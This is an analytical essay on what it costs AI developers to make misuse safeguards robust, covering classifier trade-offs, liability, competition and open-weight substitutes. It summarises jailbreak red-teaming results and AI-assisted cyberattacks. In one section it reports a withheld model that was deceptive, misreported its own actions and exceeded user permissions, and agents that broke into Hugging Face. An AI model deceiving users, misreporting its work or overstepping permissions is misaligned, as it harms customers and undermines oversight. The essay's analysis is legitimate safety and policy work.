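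Shultz and colleagues argue that Europe's strictest rules apply to the largest platforms while most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members were online, and sites had placed links to AI undressing tools on pages about another 22. The audit shows that small sites do harm, but it covered only small sites, so it can't show that they do most of it. Grok's 3 million images in 11 days suggest that one large platform with poor safeguards can quickly do a great deal of harm.

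### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. Weak safeguards seem at first to be the cause. The company did not advertise a lack of restrictions as xAI did, but it faced similar accusations of selling an unsafe product. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families sued, blaming the app after their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves.

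In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes development costs and reports debts of more than $50 million. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company had made its product worse for users and was still losing large amounts of cash.

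Costs therefore look like the main cause, with the lawsuits making things worse. A profitable company could probably have survived the same lawsuits, and a company with Character.AI's costs might have failed even without them. The word "potential" suggests that the company was worried about future damages as well as any it already owed. The possibility of damages can deter investors before a court awards anything, because their money may go to claimants.

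The bankruptcy also shows a weakness in civil suits. Law360 reports that the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. That bid is less than half the company's reported debts, so families who win damages might receive only part of what they are owed. A start-up can cause more harm than it can pay for, and its founders know this when they decide how much to spend on safeguards. The threat of damages should weigh more heavily on SpaceX or Google.

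### Harms that nobody can trace

These constraints all work best when a victim can see the harm and knows which company to blame. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on X has the picture as evidence and can usually see that Grok made it. A hospital hit by ransomware cannot know whether the attacker used an AI model to write it, let alone which one. Companies such as Venice.ai and Abliteration.ai have names, offices and paying customers, so a court could reach them, but only if someone connected a particular crime to their models. The legal cost of permissiveness is therefore likely to be highest for sexual images and lower for hacking or biology, where the damage could be much greater.

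Downloadable models are even harder to restrain. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined send photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight family. A regulator can order such a site to close, but the operator can open another with the same model, and copies stay in circulation even if the original disappears. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which could deter businesses that build on them in Europe. But someone who runs an altered copy at home has no app-store listing or card account to lose, and the authorities usually notice only if that person shares the result.

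## How much robustness can one developer afford?

Through lawsuits and fines, permissive developers pay for some of the harm their models cause, and strict developers lose customers when their models refuse requests. A developer has to weigh these losses when it decides how hard its safeguards should be to get around. It can make them more robust by widening the safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests, or by building a better classifier, which takes time and money.

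### When does a developer stop tightening?

Suppose a developer cares only about profit and tightens its filter one step at a time. The first steps stop the most blatant requests and bother few honest customers. Later steps stop fewer harmful requests and block more harmless ones, so at some point another step isn't worth it. The developer stops when:

*profit lost to one more step of false positives* = *harm the step prevents* × *developer's share of that harm*

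The lost monthly profit is the product of five numbers: the number of users, the share who ask harmless questions in a sensitive field such as biology, the extra share of those users whom the step blocks, the share of blocked users who leave, and the monthly profit from each user who leaves.

The harm prevented is an expected value. A step that lowers the monthly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 100,000 prevents $100,000 of expected harm a month.

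The developer's share is the part of the harm that the developer itself would have paid for, through damages, fines or business lost after a scandal. If victims could trace one in five such harms to the developer and recover half their losses, its share would be 10%, and people outside the company would bear the other 90%. A developer that considers only its own profit ignores their losses, so it stops tightening earlier than they would want.

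### A worked example

A hypothetical service has a million users who each pay $20 a month. Ten per cent of them ask harmless questions in a sensitive field, the filter blocks 30% of that group, and 5% of the blocked users leave. The company loses 1,500 users and 0.15% of its monthly revenue. All these numbers are invented. The 5% is a guess because studies of refusals have measured how many users abandon a conversation, not how many cancel a subscription.

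| Scenario | Users blocked | Users who leave | Monthly revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30,000 | 1,500 | $30,000 (0.15%) |
| 20% of blocked users leave | 30,000 | 6,000 | $120,000 (0.6%) |
| 85% fewer blocks, 5% leave | 4,500 | 225 | $4,500 (0.02%) |
| 85% fewer blocks, 20% leave | 4,500 | 900 | $18,000 (0.09%) |

The 85% figure is the drop in fallbacks that Anthropic reported for its biology classifier. In this example, an improvement of that size more than offsets a fourfold rise in the share of blocked users who leave.

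The losses grow if people keep leaving. If 5% of the remaining blocked users left every month and nobody replaced them, about 13,800 would be gone after a year, and monthly revenue would be 1.4% lower. One business that spends $30,000 a month brings in as much revenue as all 1,500 departing subscribers in the starting case, so a developer with many customers in biotechnology could lose far more than these percentages.

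Dividing the filter into three steps, each with an invented amount of prevented harm, shows where the developer would stop. The developer's share is 10%, and for simplicity the whole $20 counts as profit.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless users newly blocked | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected harm prevented per month | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's 10% share | $70,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
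| Profit lost if 5% of blocked users leave | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Profit lost if 20% leave | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit lost if 5% leave and the classifier blocks 85% fewer | $750 | $1,500 | $2,250 |

In the starting case, the developer takes the first two steps and skips the third, which would cost it $15,000 and save it $10,000. Skipping it leaves other people exposed to $90,000 a month of expected harm. If an attractive rival raises the share who leave to 20%, the developer takes only the first step. A better classifier makes all three steps worthwhile, even when 20% leave.

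Greater liability also helps. If the developer's share of the harm doubled to 20%, the third step would save it $20,000 and cost $15,000, so it would take all three. Stronger liability rules or better methods of tracing a crime to the model that assisted it might achieve this. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but argues that it isn't enough on its own. The essay he discusses, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that regulation should add to liability, not replace it, and that obeying the regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

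But stricter safeguards are not always better for the public. Blocked users lose something even if they don't leave. A biologist's experiment might take a week longer, for example, and the developer has little reason to count that loss. If each blocked user loses $10 worth of help a month, the third step costs users $150,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm. Competition would then do some good by discouraging that step. It leads to too little protection only when the harm a step would prevent to outsiders exceeds the harm it would do to blocked users, and nobody can measure either very well.

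### What robustness has cost Anthropic

The best published figures on the trade-offs of robustness come from Anthropic's work on classifiers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. Listing the permitted subjects was essential for keeping false positives down.

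The paper reports results for two different systems. Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 to break a prototype, and in more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be used in a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, this version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how robust the practical version was.

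A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared that generation of classifiers with three newer designs. The first reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. The second adds a small classifier that checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The third, the production system, replaces the small classifier with a "probe", a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model produces anyway, which adds almost no computation.

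| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The production system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation. They present it as a large improvement on the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the two papers probably tested different versions at different thresholds. The reduction in computation is far more impressive.

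In the worked example, computing costs the developer more than lost customers do. Suppose a quarter of the service's revenue goes on running its model. The old system, which adds 23.7% to that bill, would cost about $1.2 million a month, or 40 times what the filter loses in subscriptions. If the new production system costs 3.5% as much, it would add about $41,000 a month. The developer gains a net $75,000 a month from the first two steps of tightening, which would pay for the new system but not the old one. A strict filter costs about as much to run as a lenient one, so computing costs have little effect on where a developer sets its threshold. But they do affect whether a company with thin profits runs a robust filter at all.

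The evidence that the production system is more robust than its predecessor is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the previous generation's rate, so the difference could be due to chance. They also spent more than 1,700 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

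A jailbreak that gets past the filter may also give the attacker a worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised ordinary graduate-level science questions in two different ways, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

A refusal rate of one query in 2,000 would hardly trouble any company, but it applies to a far narrower set of subjects than Fable 5's safeguards covered at launch. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, so scientists probably get more false positives than other users. A developer can fairly easily maintain strong protection around a few weapons-related subjects, but covering whole professions costs much more business because it blocks customers who need those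 subjects every day.

### Why a permissive rival need not drag others down

A permissive competitor can give a strict developer less reason to loosen, depending on which customers the competitor attracts. Suppose the people who mind refusals most choose the permissive service from the start. The strict developer's remaining customers are then unusually tolerant, and perhaps only 1% of those it blocks will leave instead of 5%. In the worked example, the second step of tightening would cost $2,000 a month instead of $10,000, and the third would cost $3,000 instead of $15,000. All three steps would then pay for themselves, although the developer would be smaller than it would have been without the rival.

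This kind of sorting works best when the permissive service, like Venice.ai, is clearly different and somewhat worse at everything else. People who care a great deal about avoiding refusals will accept a weaker model, and everyone else stays with their current provider.

Sorting fails when a rival is just as capable and only a little more permissive. Even mildly annoyed customers can then switch without giving anything up, as in the example where 20% leave. Anthropic should therefore worry more about OpenAI refusing slightly less than about a start-up that refuses nothing. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic's biology safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes use this against the company when selling their own models. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record at the time and gave no figures for lost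 sales. Still, his claim fits the model, because a slightly lower refusal rate could decide the purchase for a biology company comparing two leading models.

### What theories of competition predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the fear of a race to the bottom in AI. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

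A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more than a rival's. But the team already wins one race in *n*, and those wins become slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

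*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both choose complete safety.

The results change when every team knows everyone's capability. The leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. The leader is therefore more cautious when its lead is bigger. Amodei describes something similar at Anthropic. According to Constantin, he said that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and kept them from the general public until June while it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards.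 He said that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, and that the risk is lowest when no team knows its own capabilities or anyone else's. AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because public benchmarks show them how close their rivals are.

The racing model fits the development of new AI systems better than it fits refusals. In the model, the winner takes everything, but chatbot companies share a market, so a company that refuses too much loses only some subscriptions. Refusing requests also doesn't slow research much, except through lost revenue. The model is too pessimistic in these respects, but it is too optimistic about how seriously companies will take the risk. It assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the winning team hoped to gain,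 which gives the team a reason to be careful, whereas a company whose model helps a criminal may lose nothing.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what would help companies avoid such a race. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would prefer that everyone be careful but each is tempted to cut corners. Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, when they share the benefits of cooperating and the damage from failing to, and when a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by being careless alone.

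By most of these standards, cooperation on refusals should be possible. In the worked example, being careful alone costs 0.15% of revenue, and a careless rival can gain no more than the same 1,500 customers. A disaster involving one company's model would also probably bring tighter regulation for all of them. The weak point is trust, because a company can count how often its rival refuses harmless questions but can't easily tell how well the rival's safeguards withstand attack. The rival could therefore agree to a common standard of robustness and then quietly fall short of it.

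In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that companies can influence each other without an agreement. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that a practice is possible and rivals copy it to attract staff, customers or good publicity. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic. In the cost model, recruits who prefer careful employers give a developer another reason to tighten its safeguards. The effect should be strongest for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing risk reports, and weaker for the strength of a classifier.

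*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a social media platform that removes posts to make more money. It finds that moderation can attract users, because many people would rather join a site without extreme content. A platform funded by subscriptions always gains from better moderation technology, while one funded by advertising may not. Most AI developers charge subscriptions or usage fees, so this result suggests that they have a commercial reason to invest in more accurate classifiers even if no regulator asks them to.

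However, refusals don't attract chatbot users the way moderation attracts social media users. Someone who reads a social network benefits directly when the platform removes abuse. A chatbot's user never sees what other people ask it, so blocking a stranger's request for malware doesn't improve that user's experience. Developers can gain a reputation for safety, which matters to schools and large employers, but the benefit is less direct. Liu and colleagues' model therefore probably overstates how much protection an AI company would choose to please its customers.

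### Lenient vehicle inspectors

There is evidence from another market that competition can weaken safeguards. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Car owners want to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution if a dirty car passes. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient even though leniency was illegal.

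In both markets, the customer wants a yes and a stranger may be harmed by it. But garages were under more pressure to say yes, because rules limited what they could charge, which left them less room to compete on price, and because customers bought almost nothing from them except the pass. An AI developer can keep a customer it sometimes refuses by offering a cheaper or more capable model, as Anthropic did when it cut Fable's price. The study is therefore a better guide to sellers with interchangeable products, such as companies that rent out the same altered open-weight model, than to developers with a large lead in quality.

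It also suggests that we should expect trouble if leading models become equally good and equally cheap, because permissiveness would then be one of the few ways left to stand out. The inspectors' example shows that making leniency illegal isn't enough when enforcement is weak, since the garages were already breaking the law.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold, so competition leaves developers some room for caution. Only Anthropic's decision concerned misuse, though.

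OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it also fell short on staying within the tasks and permissions users had given it. These are failures of alignment, because the model did things its users hadn't asked for. Safeguards against misuse address a different problem, which is what users ask a model to do.

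The difference matters for the cost model because a misaligned assistant harms its paying customers first. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files unsupervised will be angry if the agent goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI would have borne much of that harm itself, through cancelled contracts and damaged trust, so it had a strong commercial reason to withhold the model whatever its rivals were doing. Cancelling the launch also didn't require OpenAI to refuse any harmless requests.

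OpenAI also lost less by cancelling the model than it might seem. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. Its customers therefore already had new models to buy. OpenAI did give up what Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement, especially on tasks that a model handles without human help. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident caused by a model exceeding its permissions would have been especially damaging.

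### Why Anthropic paused its releases

Anthropic's pause is a much better test. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers didn't yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. Its aim, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

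In the same essay, Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Some news reports merged this delay, which concerns how Anthropic builds a model, with the pause on general releases. The pause concerns how Anthropic protects models from misuse once they are on sale, so it bears directly on how much robustness a developer can afford.

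A pause costs far more than a strict filter. In the worked example, if a new model would have raised revenue by 5%, holding it back costs $1 million a month, more than 30 times the subscription revenue lost to the filter. Anthropic could have done what it did in June, when it launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin and improved the classifier later. Its decision to wait this time suggests it didn't think a wider margin would be enough, perhaps because a successful jailbreak does more harm as models become more capable.

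Anthropic is also paying for better classifiers. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Those people could have been improving its next product. Anthropic has enough revenue to afford this, but a start-up with 50 engineers couldn't do it.

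Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been relieved that the company was reducing the risk of a disaster, or of harsher regulation. However, the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have attracted buyers. One morning's share price is weak evidence of how much the pause will cost in sales.

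Futurism quotes a February 2026 policy in which Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That warning was about pausing development, and Anthropic can stop selling new models without stopping its research. But a rival that releases a similar model while Anthropic's sales are paused can win customers whom Anthropic may struggle to get back.

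The pause shows that a leading developer can afford to give up sales for caution, at least briefly, but not how long it would do so if it lost its lead. Anthropic already had some of the most capable models on sale, and OpenAI had just cancelled a launch of its own, so waiting was less risky than it would have been against an equally good rival that was releasing freely. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that outsiders can't see. Government pressure could have forced this pause, since export controls had already taken Fable 5 off the market once. If Anthropic expected officials to block a poorly protected model anyway, it gave up much less by pausing than the lost sales suggest.

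## What do strict safeguards achieve when uncensored models are available?

Anthropic's pause protects people only if criminals who can't use its newest models can't find equally good ones elsewhere. Anyone can download thousands of uncensored models, and Abliteration.ai rents out an altered copy of one of the best open-weight models. Critics of strict safeguards conclude that refusing requests drives away customers and hurts honest users without preventing any harm, because misusers switch to another model. They have a point about hacking, since freely available models are extremely useful for organising various kinds of cyberattack, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

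How far the objection holds depends on what misusers can do after they switch:

*harm prevented* = *harm they would do with the strict developer's model* − *harm they do with the next-best option*

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding with a leading model. If that model refuses, 30 give up and 70 turn to an open-weight model that gives them a 5% chance. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 20 to 3.5. If the open-weight model also gives a 20% chance, the number falls only to 14, and if nobody gives up either, it stays at 20. The numbers are invented, but they show that refusals achieve nothing only when the substitute is just as good and everyone turns to it.

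When misusers can switch to an uncensored model, each added restriction prevents less harm than it would if they couldn't, so even a developer that considered everyone's losses, not just its own, would choose to be less strict.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the capability gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of summaries from a group that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag for general ability and for hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. They published their results in *How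 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), respectively.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
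| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models look weaker on private tests than on public ones, probably because developers can train towards tests they can see. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Estimates based only on public tests or a developer's own scores are therefore likely to understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

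AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had shrunk. Epoch's later estimate is at the long end of AISI's range, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. Different tests could easily account for a two-month difference.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model was only about four months behind closed models in hacking, but closed models had improved sharply in April. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. CAISI had switched off Anthropic's filters for this test, so the comparison shows roughly how much additional hacking ability those filters were keeping from the public.

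Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, narrowed that gap. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder than the early ones, so Kimi K3 was further behind the US models than the step counts suggest. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, though the simulation had no staff defending the network.

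Altered models could lag further behind than these estimates imply if removing their refusals also makes them less capable. Abliteration.ai denies that this happened to its altered GLM-5.3. CAISI did not test any altered models, so its results neither support nor contradict that claim.

In hacking, though, an attacker may not need an altered model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state one. AISI also found that the refusals of recent open-weight models hardly hindered its tests. If altering a model makes it less capable, that loss therefore matters more in areas where the original model refuses reliably.

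### The same flaws from weaker models

The substitution objection seems right in the case of the June bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic gave other models the tasks that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

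Anthropic wanted the government to lift its export controls at the time, so it had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much help it gave the weaker models. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can find it again more easily than an attacker can find an unknown one. But if the result is right, blocking Amazon's technique kept very little from attackers who could download Kimi K2.7, while the new classifier interrupted more ordinary coding.

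Anthropic has since included substitution in a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion, capability gain, if weaker or widely available tools can already do what it unlocks. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Under this scale, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe as open-weight models improve, even if Fable 5 doesn't change. Lowering the rating makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor reason to stop protecting a whole subject, since substitutes may still be unable to do other tasks in it.

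Anthropic argues that people could not find Fable 5's biology abilities elsewhere. If so, refusing a dangerous request has an effect, because a misuser who switches to another model gets a worse answer. The evidence includes the company's own test, in which models of this class beat specialised protein models at predicting changes to a virus's shell. That test does not cover the many other skills a dangerous project would need, and the claim may not stay true for long.

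There is little outside evidence on biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its hacking results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer may even slow down someone trying to misuse the model. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions in general science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On harder scientific reasoning, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%.

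These scores suggest that refusing to answer textbook biology questions achieves little, because open-weight models can answer them almost as well. Strict safeguards are easier to justify for difficult design and laboratory problems, but even there, any lead over open-weight models could disappear within a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that AI models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some specialised areas of chemistry and biology. If open-weight models lag as far behind in biology as they do in general, they may have reached that level already.

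### What attackers use

Reports of real attacks show that attackers use models outside the strict developers' control. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, in which attackers used AI agents with software originally written for testing defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

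Illegal resellers sell access to models that run on a company's servers, which complicates the objection that attackers can switch to uncensored models. Nobody needs an illegal seller to get a free open-weight model, so these buyers presumably want closed ones. Some attackers evidently don't think open-weight models are good enough, or don't want the trouble of running one. Resale helps them avoid identity checks, but the provider's classifiers still screen every request.

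Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities. They made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A model for that kind of work needs to be cheap and adequate, and it hardly matters if it is six months behind the best.

Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents. Loui says that older models such as DeepSeek's have weak safeguards and work well enough for many attackers. In one case, an attacker gave a model rudimentary instructions to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

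This evidence does not prove that refusals drove the attackers to open-weight models. The NCSC does not say how many attacks used them, or whether the attackers had tried a stricter model first. Price could also explain the choice. AISI estimates that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal attacking thousands of systems might choose DeepSeek for its price even if Claude never refused a request.

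Restrictions seem to have held some criminals back. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that restricted access and high costs were among the barriers that had slowed criminals' adoption of AI, and that both are starting to fall. It also describes underground markets that sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services. Few attackers would pay for these if they could all get equal help for free. Safeguards that force people to pay, wait or risk being cheated by another criminal still prevent some attacks.

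### What a few months are worth

The best argument for strict safeguards is that they delay misuse of the newest abilities. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Vetted-access schemes such as Glasswing and Daybreak are also meant to give defenders this head start. Epoch estimated in October that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model for hacking, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. By withholding Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic therefore seems to have kept the model's best hacking skills from most attackers for at least several months.

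However, that time helps only if defenders use it. Most of the weaknesses in the NCSC's cases were old, and the organisations could have fixed them long before. Some organisations had probably had years of warning, so another six months would not necessarily have helped.

Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests, because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Even if a closed model helps find and fix a flaw, an open-weight model may be enough to attack anyone who hasn't installed the published fix.

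Refusals also push some attackers to downloaded models, where the developer can't monitor them. On its own service, a developer can watch accounts, notice a pattern and warn the victims. This is a reason to combine refusals with monitoring, and perhaps to allow some low-risk requests when substitutes are plentiful. It doesn't justify helping with an attack that no open-weight model could manage, since a warning may come too late.

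Strict safeguards can also block the defenders meant to benefit from the delay. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an emergency, while many hospitals struggle to install ordinary updates.

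### Clauses that let developers match their rivals

Some developers have written the substitution argument into their safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

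The October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a similar passage. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards in such a case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that it would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

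The argument for these clauses follows from the formula for harm prevented. Once an equally capable model is available without protection, a strict developer's refusals block biologists and security testers while misusers go elsewhere. A rule with no exception for this case would impose real losses for little benefit. Developers would also be tempted to abandon such a rule quietly. OpenAI's clause at least states the exception, which makes it easier to criticise, and requires a public announcement.

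Critics fear a downward spiral in which each company cites its rivals' looser safeguards to justify loosening its own. Suppose three developers sell equally capable models. If only one refuses a dangerous request, the misuser can go to the other two, so each developer can truthfully say that refusing alone achieves almost nothing. But if all three refuse, the misuser has no equally capable model to turn to. Judging each company only by the extra risk it adds can therefore lead all three to drop a protection that worked.

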